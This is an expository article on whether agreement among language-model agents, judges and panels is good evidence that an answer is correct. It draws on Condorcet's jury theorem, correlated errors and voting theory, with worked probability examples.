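# When agreement among AI agents is evidence of truth and when it is an artifact

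## What agreement among AI agents can show

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and answers questions. Its answers are sometimes wrong, and the person asking often has no quick way to check. Many systems that use language models therefore query one model several times, or query several models, and use the answer on which most of them agree. People have long used juries and second medical opinions in much the same way. In all these cases, agreement is evidence only to the extent that the sources would not have agreed if the answer were false. Five models may give the same date for a battle because it is the right date, or because all five learned it from the same mistaken web page.

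Here, an agent is one run of a language model that gives an answer or a verdict, with or without tools such as web search. Two runs of the same model count as two agents. A panel is a set of agents, usually runs of different models, whose answers a system combines.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement needs only one model. Most large language models (LLMs) choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different reasoning and a different answer on each run. Self-consistency is the method of sampling one model many times and taking its most frequent answer. A developer can also use that answer's frequency as a confidence score, so that 19 matching answers out of 20 indicate higher confidence than 11. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) audits this practice and the similar one of using agreement between models as a measure of confidence.

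Different models can also answer separately. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand (2026), describes how this works in the Council mode of Researcher, Microsoft's assistant for writing research reports. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report. Another model then summarises where the two agree, where they differ and what each contributed alone.

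Some agents, called judges, assess answers that someone else has given. They decide, for example, which of two responses is better, and developers use those decisions to train other models. Any single judge makes mistakes, so a common strategy is to keep a training example only when enough judges agree on it (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*).

Finally, agents may confer before they answer. *Model Capabilities*, part of the company xAI's documentation, describes a product in which several agents discuss a request, and then a leader agent writes the final answer. A procedure in which agents read one another's answers or reasons, and may revise their own, is called debate, even when no agent has a side to defend.

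Agents have different things in common depending on how they are set up. Repeated runs of one model share everything except the random draws. Separate models come from different training runs, but they may have learned from much of the same text, and they all read the same question. Agents that judge an answer also share that answer, so one persuasive error in it can mislead them all. Agents that confer also read what the others write.

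### Agreement as a likelihood ratio

Suppose that a panel agrees on some answer. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this agreement supports the answer:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{this agreement} \mid \text{the answer is true})}{P(\text{this agreement} \mid \text{the answer is false})}$$

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on the ratio between the probability that the agents would agree on an answer if it were true and the probability that they would agree on it if it were false. Multiplying the odds that the answer is true by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the agreement. With a ratio of 10, even odds become 10 to 1, or about 91%, but an answer that had a 1-in-100 chance rises only to about 9%. If the prompt orders every agent to reply "yes", they will agree on "yes" whatever the facts are, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement is worthless as evidence.

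How strongly agreement supports an answer depends mostly on the bottom of the fraction, which is the chance that the agents would have settled on that answer if it were false. That chance can shrink a thousandfold, while the top of the fraction can never exceed 1. The bottom is also harder to estimate than the top.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. Its central quantity is competence, the probability that a voter (here, an agent) answers a question of a given kind correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the theorem in its modern form. There are two options, of which one is correct. All voters have the same competence *p*, and *p* is above one half. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. For an odd number *n*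 of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{h>n/2} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *h* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *h* that makes a majority. When competence is above 50%, the total grows with *n* and approaches 1. With a competence of 60%, the majority is right 64.8% of the time among three voters and 75.3% among eleven. With a competence of 40%, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and among eleven voters it is right only 24.7% of the time.

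We can compare three agents that are each right 80% of the time with three copies of one such agent, which always give the same answer.

| Outcome | Three independent agents | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 80% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 0% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 20% |

The independent agents produce a correct majority in 51.2 + 38.4 = 89.6% of cases, compared with 80% for one agent. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer from the independent agents is right 0.512/0.520 = 98.5% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.008 = 64. A unanimous answer from the copies is right 80% of the time, with a ratio of 4, the same as one agent's answer. If the answer had a 1-in-10 chance of being right beforehand, three matching independent votes would raise that to 88%, and three copied votes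 would raise it to 31%. The user sees three matching answers whether the agents are independent or copies. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that in any binary panel, a unanimously wrong vote looks the same as a unanimously right one.

A two-to-one vote from the independent agents is right only 80% of the time, no more than a single vote, because the dissenter cancels one member of the majority. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, works this out in general. Under Condorcet's assumptions the likelihood ratio is

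$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

where *m* is the margin, the number of votes for the answer minus the number against. Neither the size of the panel nor the percentage in favour makes any further difference. A vote of 507 to 493 therefore supports its verdict more strongly than a vote of 12 to 0, since a margin of 14 beats a margin of 12.

Most people will resist that conclusion, with some reason. A thousand agents that split almost evenly look like a thousand coin tosses rather than agents with a competence of 80%. List's formula takes the competence as known. Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* instead starts from a uniform prior over competences and updates it on the vote, so the size of the panel matters as well as the margin. This approach seems more realistic for AI agents, because a model's average score on a set of test questions is a poor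 guide to its competence on the question at hand.

List's formula also requires each agent to be equally reliable whichever answer is true, and judges may easily fail this condition. For example, lenient judges might approve 95% of correct answers but also 50% of wrong ones. Each approval then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in favor of the answer being correct, and three independent approvals have a combined ratio of about 7. Each rejection has a ratio of 10 in favor of the answer being wrong, and three independent rejections have a combined ratio of 1,000. Unanimous approval from these judges is therefore much weaker evidence than unanimous rejection.

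Agreement is stronger evidence of truth when a question has more than two options, provided that errors scatter. Suppose the three independent agents face five options, equally probable beforehand, and spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong ones. They will rarely agree on a wrong answer, and a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If every mistake lands on the same tempting option, the figure falls back to 98.5%. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) states more generally that agreement can be both high and wrong only when one particular wrong answer attracts the votes. When errors scatter, the agents can also be less accurate. With several options, the most popular answer in a large enough independent group is almost surely right if each member is more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one, even if each picks the correct option less than half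 the time.

### Separate votes can still fail together

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions for AI panels to satisfy, and the term has two meanings. Agents are causally independent when none of them influences another, as with voters in a secret ballot who have never spoken. Their votes are probabilistically independent when learning how one agent voted gives no information about how another did. Causal independence does not imply probabilistic independence.

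Jurors who vote in secret, without copying one another, can all convict an innocent defendant after honestly weighing testimony from the same lying witness. The witness is a common cause, meaning anything that influences several agents' answers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room as common causes. For AI agents, they would include shared training text, an ambiguous instruction in the prompt and a false web page that every agent retrieves.

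Such causes usually make votes go the same way. If one juror turns out to be right, the evidence was probably not misleading, so the next juror is more likely to be right too. Likewise, one juror's error makes it more likely that the next juror is wrong. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing each other, but it doesn't stop the witness from influencing them all.

Good agents' answers should be correlated because they all depend on the truth, much as the readings of two working thermometers both rise on a warm day. The jury model therefore allows votes to be correlated in this way. List states the weaker assumption of conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is known, the agents' votes carry no information about one another. Correlation that remains once the true answer is known weakens agreement as evidence, and later theorems show how much of Condorcet's result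 still holds despite it.

Answers sampled repeatedly from one model can add little evidence when they agree, even though no run influences another. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if the prompt and settings stay fixed, a model's answers to one question are strictly independent draws, each with the same probability of being right. But that probability can vary from question to question. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate on average. One has an 80% chance of being right on every question, while the other is always right on 80 questions in a hundred and always wrong on the remaining 20. Three matching answers from the first model have a likelihood ratio of 64, but three from the second have a ratio of only 4, the same as a single answer. When a model's chance of being right on a question is below one half, drawing more samples makes a wrong majority more certain, and the votes alone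 don't show that the majority is wrong.

Agents that confer also give up causal independence. Their agreement can still be evidence, because an agent that reads a sound argument may drop a mistake. But discussion tends to make agreement on an answer more probable whether the answer is true or false, so it can raise or lower the likelihood ratio. Philosophers also speak of reasoning independence, which a person has if they hear every opinion and still make up their own mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the three notions of independence entails another.

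### Where evidence about the agents' errors comes from

Votes alone cannot show how often a panel of AI agents would agree on something false. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, show this for agents that pick out items for a human expert. In their invented example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 conference papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Unless one assumes that the reviewers err independently, the nominations alone are consistent with the experts accepting any number of the 200, from none to all. Once the experts have ruled, we know that 60% of the nominated papers are good, but the reviewers may still have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of all the good papers. Records of which reviewer found which paper can narrow that range, if one assumes that reviewers tend to find the same good papers. Without assumptions about the reviewers, estimating how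 many good papers they missed requires checking papers they did not nominate, for instance a random sample.

Research on AI agents relies mostly on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, for outside checks. Existing benchmark records show how often two models err on the same question, and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Researchers can use these records to calculate the error correlation, which measures how strongly one agent's errors are associated with another's. This comes close to directly measuring the denominator of the likelihood ratio for similar questions. It does not identify why the agents err together, because a hard question, a mistake in the answer key and shared training text can all look the same in the records. Theory can predict how a given correlation would affect a vote, but only under assumptions about the pattern of errors that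 the correlation does not determine.

Experiments can go further because the researcher chooses which models to ask and how many times. Asking one model the same question repeatedly separates occasional mistakes, which a majority vote corrects, from mistakes the model makes on nearly every run. Polling different models tests whether some of those persistent mistakes are specific to one model. Others will remain, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the shared-error floor as the share of questions on which every agent gives the same wrong answer. Checking for agreement cannot reveal these errors. A panel may beat its average member because its members make different errors or merely because it includes one strong model, so researchers also need to compare the panel with that model alone.

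The effect of debate can be measured by comparing the agents' answers before and after they talk, with an equal number of agents that vote without talking as a control. Agreement is expected to rise during debate, so a rise proves little. The more important measure is whether right answers replaced wrong ones more often than the reverse. Comparing the agents' stated reasons can reveal superficial agreement, as when two agents reach the same verdict from contradictory premises. Matching reasons are harder to interpret, because agents that learned the same false premise will also give matching reasons.

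The most direct way to test whether a common cause explains agents' agreement is to change that cause. Researchers can give the agents different prompts, documents or underlying models and see whether their errors become less correlated while their accuracy holds steady. Accuracy matters because independence alone doesn't make a vote informative. An agent that answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin errs independently of the others, but its vote has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is no evidence for either answer.

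## Voting theory when voters share causes of error

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large group of barely competent voters is almost never wrong. If 100,000 independent voters each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give this figure as a reason to distrust the theorem's premises, since no real electorate is so reliable. They blame the assumption of independence. Later theorems still imply that larger groups do better, but not that very large groups are infallible. These theorems matter for AI panels because it is easy to run a model again but hard to get a run that doesn't share the first one's causes of error.

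### Holding the shared causes fixed

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent. Suppose the advisers don't talk to one another, but the published figures make the banks look much healthier than they are. Most sensible economists will then wrongly predict growth, just as honest jurors make the same mistake when a witness lies to them.

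This dependence disappears once the common causes are held fixed. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if several events are correlated but do not influence one another, they have common causes, and they are independent given those causes. On occasions when the bank figures mislead in exactly this way, knowing that one economist erred doesn't help predict whether another did. The remaining causes of error are private, such as a quarrel at home that spoils one economist's judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume that votes are independent given the whole problem, meaning the true answer and every common cause of the votes. This is easier to defend than independence given the true answer alone, though it still requires that the votes don't influence each other directly.

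The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds this idea into what it calls the conditional jury theorem. Let *x* stand for the facts that we hold fixed. The theorem has two premises:

- Given any value of *x*, whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.
- Given any value of *x*, every voter has the same competence, and it is above one half.

The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches 1, just as in Condorcet's version.

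The two premises don't contradict each other, but realistic decisions hardly ever satisfy both. Independence is plausible only if *x* includes nearly all the common causes. But some combinations of those causes are unlucky, such as a lying witness who seems honest, and in those cases most voters are wrong. For competence above one half to be plausible, *x* must include very little, so that the unlucky cases are averaged in with the rest, and then the votes are correlated again. A model's benchmark score is competence in the coarsest sense, averaged over every kind of question in the set.

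### Large groups that improve but stay fallible

Large groups are not always more accurate than small ones, even when voters are right more than half the time on average. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. The majority in a large group gets almost every easy problem right, but on difficult problems it becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows. Across all problems, a single voter is right 74% of the time, a majority of 101 voters about 71%, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%.

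To exclude such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann require that competence be high more often than it is low. More exactly, a competence of 51% must be at least as probable as one of 49%, a competence of 60% at least as probable as one of 40%, and so on for every such pair. The example fails because a competence of 49% turns up half the time and a competence of 51% never does. With this premise and independence given the facts, they prove what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem. Larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but the probability that the majority is right approaches

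$$P\left(p_x > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\left(p_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p_x$ is the voters' competence given the facts *x*. In other words, an enormous group gets the easy problems right, gets the difficult ones wrong and is no better than a coin toss on those in between. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the limit is 80%.

The same reasoning shows how much a unanimous AI panel can establish. Suppose that questions have two possible answers and that nine questions in ten are fair, with each agent 90% accurate on them. The tenth question is misleading, and each agent is only 10% accurate on it. Average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Given the type of question, the agents err independently. Nine agents are then all right with probability

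$$0.9 \times 0.9^9 + 0.1 \times 0.1^9 \approx 0.349$$

and all wrong with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.1^9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.039$$

The odds that a unanimous answer is right are therefore 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Someone who knew only the 82% average and treated the votes as independent would raise the odds of 82 to 18 to the ninth power and get about 845,000 to 1.

| Agents that agree | Actual chance that they are right | Chance if the votes were independent |
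|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 99.9999% |

The second matching vote adds a good deal of evidence, the third adds a little, and the rest add almost nothing. After three matching votes, the only serious doubt left is whether the question is misleading. More votes don't reduce that doubt, because the agents agree as readily on misleading questions as on fair ones. The probability that their shared answer is correct therefore never exceeds 90%, however many agents agree.

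Making fewer questions misleading does raise the limit. If a better search tool turned half of the misleading questions into fair ones, the limit would rise to 95%. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a similar lesson for democracies. In their model, education and discussion can help by turning difficult problems into easy ones. In Condorcet's model, education and discussion hardly matter because a large crowd is infallible without them, and discussion may even do harm by making votes dependent.

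These theorems also assume that all voters are equally competent. When competence varies, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one, even if everyone votes independently. For example, if an agent that is right 90% of the time votes with two agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

### One body of evidence

In many cases, the most important common cause is that everyone has seen the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004) say in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is true of many expert panels and arguably all courtroom cases. In Condorcet's model, the facts of the crime affect each juror's vote separately, whereas in theirs the facts affect the votes only through the shared evidence. A larger jury therefore interprets the evidence more reliably but learns nothing new about the crime. As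 the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Some juries therefore can never establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large they are. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points the wrong way in 5% of cases of either kind. A million jurors who all convict can show at most that the evidence points to guilt, which makes guilt 95% likely. If the court requires 99%, it needs more evidence. The same kind of limit applies to a thousand agents that all answer from the same three retrieved web pages.

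The limit would not apply if each new voter brought new evidence. If doctors each run their own test on a patient, every test adds information, and the majority of a very large number of doctors could be practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the only case in which infallibility is possible, and as probably uncommon. Something about the patient's physiology may distort every test in the same way, giving the tests a common cause of error. Agents that run separate experiments or search separate archives are closer to these doctors than agents that reread one document, but they too may share a faulty method.

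### Opinion leaders

An older way to model dependence is to add an opinion leader, whose view each voter copies with probability π and otherwise ignores. For AI agents the leader might be a draft answer that appears in every agent's prompt. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, converts the strength of this influence into an ordinary correlation. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes, given the true answer, is

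$$r = \pi^2$$

The correlation between two voters is the square of the probability that each copies the leader, because their votes have a common source only when both copy. If each voter copies half the time, the correlation is only 0.25.

A large group can reliably correct its leader's mistakes only if voters follow the leader rarely enough. Suppose that the leader and voters are all 80% accurate, and that each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π) × 0.8. This is above one half when π is below 0.375. At π = 0.3, voters are right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be correct. At π = 0.5, they are right only 40% of the time in those cases, so the majority repeats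 the leader's mistakes and is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

Copying can also make a majority more accurate if the leader is good enough, so correlation between votes does not prove that the group has become less reliable. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) notes that Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders could make majorities more reliable under certain conditions. For example, three independent voters who are each 80% accurate reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If each of them copies a 95% accurate leader half the time, the votes become correlated, but the majority is right about 94% of the time.

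### The effective number of votes

A common summary of correlation is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's does. To derive it, score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With accuracy *p*, each score has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the error correlation, which we take to be the same for every pair of agents, so that each pair has covariance *rv*. The sum of *k* scores contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, and dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*²:

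$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{kv + k(k-1)rv}{k^2} = v\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

*k* agents are equivalent to *k* independent votes when *r* is 0, and to one vote when *r* is 1. When *r* is 0.3, nine agents are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more agents can never raise that number above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

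By the variance formula, if *r* stays fixed while the group grows, the variance never falls below *rv*. A large correlated group can still succeed if the average correlation shrinks towards zero, because the variance then does too, and the share of correct votes settles at the voters' average accuracy. The majority is right as long as that average stays clearly above one half. Pivato proves a much more general version of this result, which covers choices among several options and estimates of quantities as well as yes-or-no votes. It requires the average covariance between voters to become small as the population grows, which can happen in a social network without too many connections, or after a discussion in which nobody has too much influence.

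A thousand voters might be split into a hundred groups of ten, with each group reading its own newspaper. Votes within a group may be strongly correlated, but the average correlation between pairs of voters is low because most pairs come from different groups. Adding new groups with new newspapers lowers it further. By contrast, when a thousand agents have all learned from much the same text, every new agent is correlated with every existing one, so adding agents doesn't lower the average.

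Pivato's condition is sufficient for success but not necessary. In the opinion-leader example with π = 0.3, the correlation stays at 0.09 however large the group becomes, yet the majority is still almost certain to be right. Success depends on whether the common cause ever pushes competence below one half, which an average correlation doesn't show.

For the same reason, the effective number can't replace the number of voters in Condorcet's formula. The correlation describes pairs of votes, but the majority's accuracy depends on how all the panel's votes are jointly distributed. Sasahara and colleagues construct a three-member panel with correlated votes (A in the table) whose majority is right slightly more often than an independent panel's. Panel B's members have the same accuracy and correlation, but their votes are jointly distributed in a different way.

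| Outcome | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 50% | 60% |
| Two right | 30% | 0% |
| One right | 0% | 30% |
| None right | 20% | 10% |
| Majority right | 80% | 60% |
| Unanimous answer right | 71% | 86% |

In both panels, each member is right 70% of the time, the correlation between members is about 0.52, and the effective number of independent members is about 1.5. A majority of three independent members would be correct 78.4% of the time. Panel A's majority does better than that and Panel B's does much worse, yet a unanimous answer is more trustworthy from Panel B. Neither the correlation nor the effective number can account for these differences, because both are about the same in the two panels.

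The mistake is just as easy to make with unanimous votes. In the example with misleading questions, the error correlation is 0.39, so nine agents have an effective number of about 2.2. Raising the odds of 82:18 to the power 2.2 gives about 27:1, or a probability of 96%. That is much closer than 845,000:1 to the correct odds of 9:1, but still too high. The effective number accurately describes how much a panel's average score fluctuates from question to question, but it does not give the probability that the panel's verdict is true.

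### A common factor behind every vote

To find the error rate of a large panel, one has to assume something about how the shared cause works. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model that is standard in the analysis of credit risk, where many borrowers may default together. Applied to right and wrong answers, it supposes that each agent *i* has a hidden score on each question:

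$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i$$

Here *W* represents how misleading the question is and is the same for all agents, while $\varepsilon_i$ is luck specific to agent *i*. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. An agent answers correctly when its score is below the cutoff $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which makes its overall accuracy *p*. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores.

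For a question with a given value *w* of the shared factor, the agents err independently, and each is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

An infinitely large panel gets the question wrong if this probability is below one half. That happens when the numerator is negative, which means that *w* is greater than $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho}$. The panel's error rate is the probability of drawing such a *w*:

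$$\text{error of an infinite panel} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

When *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, which is about the average latent correlation that Li and Hai measured between open-weight language models from different families, the cutoff is 0.842, and dividing it by √0.6 gives 1.087. A standard normal variable is below −1.087 about 13.9% of the time, so an infinite panel would err at that rate. This is more than two thirds of the 20% error rate of a single agent. With ρ = 0.2, the infinite panel would err about 3% of the time. Li and Hai also prove that, if ρ is above zero for both good and bad answers, no other way of counting the votes can eliminate the error.

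The latent correlation ρ and the error correlation *r* are different quantities, and swapping them gives wrong results. Turning a continuous score into a yes-or-no vote throws information away. Two agents may have similar scores that fall just on either side of the cutoff, and their votes then disagree completely. For agents of equal accuracy, the conversion is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both right}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

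where the probability that both are right comes from a pair of normal variables with correlation ρ. At *p* = 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.37. Someone who put 0.37 into the formula for an infinite panel would expect it to err 8.3% of the time, when the right figure is 13.9%. Someone who put 0.6 into the formula for the effective number would conclude that no panel is worth more than 1.7 votes, when the right maximum is 2.7.

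Even with the correct *r*, the ceiling on a panel's accuracy depends on the model. If an error correlation of 0.37 comes from a common factor, an infinite panel of 80% accurate agents errs 13.9% of the time. If it comes from an equally accurate opinion leader, voters copy the leader about 61% of the time. That is well over the threshold at which the majority always follows the leader, so the infinite panel errs 20% of the time. The normal distribution in Li and Hai's model is a convenient assumption about how misleading questions vary, so its limit is best treated as an estimate. *LLMs as a Jury* has a separate formula for questions with more than two possible answers.

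### When unanimity should lower confidence

In the examples so far, each additional matching vote strengthens the evidence or leaves it unchanged, but it can also weaken it. Sasahara and colleagues cite *Too good to be true* (Gunn and colleagues, 2016) on the "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement can become less reassuring once we allow that a whole system may have failed.

Suppose that judges check an answer, and that each approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, independently. In 1% of cases, however, a fault in the prompt makes every judge approve, whatever the answer. If all *n* judges approve, the likelihood ratio in favour of the answer is

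$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.9^n + 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.2^n + 0.01}$$

| Judges, all approving | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 58 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 1.5 |

Unanimous approval becomes stronger evidence as the number of judges rises to five, because several working judges rarely all approve a wrong answer. Each judge after the fifth makes it weaker. On average, about five of fifty working judges would reject a correct answer, and all fifty would approve it only about once in 200 cases. The fault occurs once in 100 cases, so it is the more likely explanation for fifty approvals, and it produces them whether or not the answer is correct. Forty-nine approvals and one rejection would be far stronger evidence that the answer is correct, because the rejection rules out the fault.

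Unanimity starts to count against an answer when agents agree more consistently on wrong answers to misleading questions than on right answers to fair ones. Shared error alone is not enough. In the earlier example, agents agreed on the wrong answer to misleading questions 90% of the time, as often as they agreed on the right answer to fair questions, so the evidence from unanimity levelled off but never fell.

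Li and Hai find the same pattern without any total breakdown, when agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad answers than on good ones. Suppose each judge on a very large panel approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the latent correlation is 0.2 for good answers and 0.6 for bad ones. Under Li and Hai's formulas, the likelihood ratio in favour of an answer is about 19 if 90% of the judges approve it, about 4.5 if 99% do, and about 0.16 if 99.9% do. Approval by 99.9% is therefore evidence that the answer is bad. Good answers rarely get such complete support because the judges' votes on them are only weakly correlated. Bad answers usually fail, but votes on them are correlated strongly enough that nearly all the judges sometimes approve the same one.

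If the two correlations are equal and judges approve good answers more often than bad ones, this reversal can't happen in Li and Hai's model, and each further approval strengthens the case for the answer. The reversal is also no reason to distrust three matching votes, because a small panel will often agree on a correct answer by luck, and the reversal in the table starts only after five. The turning point is hard to locate in practice because it depends on how common the fault is and how completely it controls the votes, and neither can be inferred from agreement alone.

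### What a split vote shows

If perfect agreement can be suspicious, disagreement can be a sign that nothing is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues study how often users will see it. They assume *K* independent advisers, each with accuracy *p*, and say that a panel shows visible dissent when at least two advisers are on each side. With *q* = 1 − *p* and at least four advisers, its probability is

$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

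The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that nearly everyone is wrong and that nearly everyone is right. Both shrink towards zero as the panel grows, so a large panel is almost certain to split. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but there is visible dissent about 61% of the time.

As the panel grows, a correct majority and visible dissent both become nearly certain, but at different speeds. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by about *p* and the chance of a wrong majority by about √(4*pq*). These factors are equal when *p* = 4*q*, which is an accuracy of 4/5. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than visible dissent. Below it, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 advisers if they are 70% accurate and at 6 if they are 60% accurate.

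The boundary concerns what users will experience. It is not a threshold for trust, because a panel of 70% accurate advisers keeps getting more reliable after the fourteenth. The boundary also depends on the advisers' accuracy on the question at hand. If they are 51% accurate on half the questions and 89% accurate on the other half, their average is still 70%, but with 14 advisers a correct majority is more likely than visible dissent.

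The size of the majority affects how likely it is to be right. Before anyone sees the votes, a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time has a 93.8% chance of producing a correct majority, with ties broken by a coin toss. If the vote turns out to be 8 to 6, that chance falls to 84.5%, because List's formula gives odds of (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1 for a margin of two. A user is therefore right to trust the panel less after a narrow vote, but wrong to discard the majority's answer, which is still more likely to be correct than one adviser's answer taken alone (70%).

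Too little disagreement among advisers may be a sign that their errors share causes. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers with 70% accuracy, using the same common-factor model as Li and Hai. Independent advisers would visibly split on 95% of questions, while the simulated panels split on about 82.5% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and about 63% at 0.5. Correlation also made unanimous errors far more frequent, from about once in 20 million questions for independent advisers to about once in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5.

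Easy questions also produce few splits, and differences in skill between advisers can too, so one has to allow for both before attributing a low rate of splits to shared errors. Correlation can also increase dissent. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of four correlated advisers, each 70% accurate, who visibly split 40% of the time, compared with 26% for independent ones. An unusually high or low rate of splits is therefore a reason to look for dependence, but a shortfall in splits doesn't by itself measure how strong the dependence is.

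### Agents that may abstain

In every model so far, each agent must vote. Letting agents say "I don't know" might reduce their shared errors. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for agents with this option. Each agent first answers practice questions and learns after each one whether it was right. It uses this record to estimate the probability that its competence is above one half, and it votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

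The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, provided that their average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin and the threshold for voting is not so strict that competent agents abstain. In Karge's simulations, half the agents were 75% accurate and half were 35% accurate. Groups whose agents could abstain did better than groups in which everyone voted. If only the 25 better agents in a group of 50 voted, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 73% if all 50 voted. But when Karge made the threshold very strict, even the better agents could seldom meet it after 19 practice questions, and the groups did worse.

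The theorem assumes that the agents' private judgments are independent once the true answers are known, so abstention removes weak voters but does not correct shared errors. An agent's record measures its competence on questions in general. In the earlier example, every agent is right 82% of the time, so with enough practice nearly all of them would qualify to vote. They would still mostly vote for the wrong answer on the one question in ten that is misleading. Abstention would help there only if the agents could recognise that the question was misleading.

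## The theory of voting on reasons and on verdicts

Agents usually give reasons with their answers, so a panel can vote on the reasons as well as the answers. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each reason and derives the verdict from the results. In a conclusion-based procedure, each member derives a verdict from its own reasons, and the group votes only on the verdicts. Self-consistency is conclusion-based because it counts final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. The two procedures can produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions.

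### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three agents review a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant breached it (Q).

| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent reasons correctly from its own premises, yet a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". The defendant is therefore liable if the agents vote on the premises but not if they vote on the verdicts. The conflict arises because only agent A belongs to both the majority that accepts P and the majority that accepts Q.

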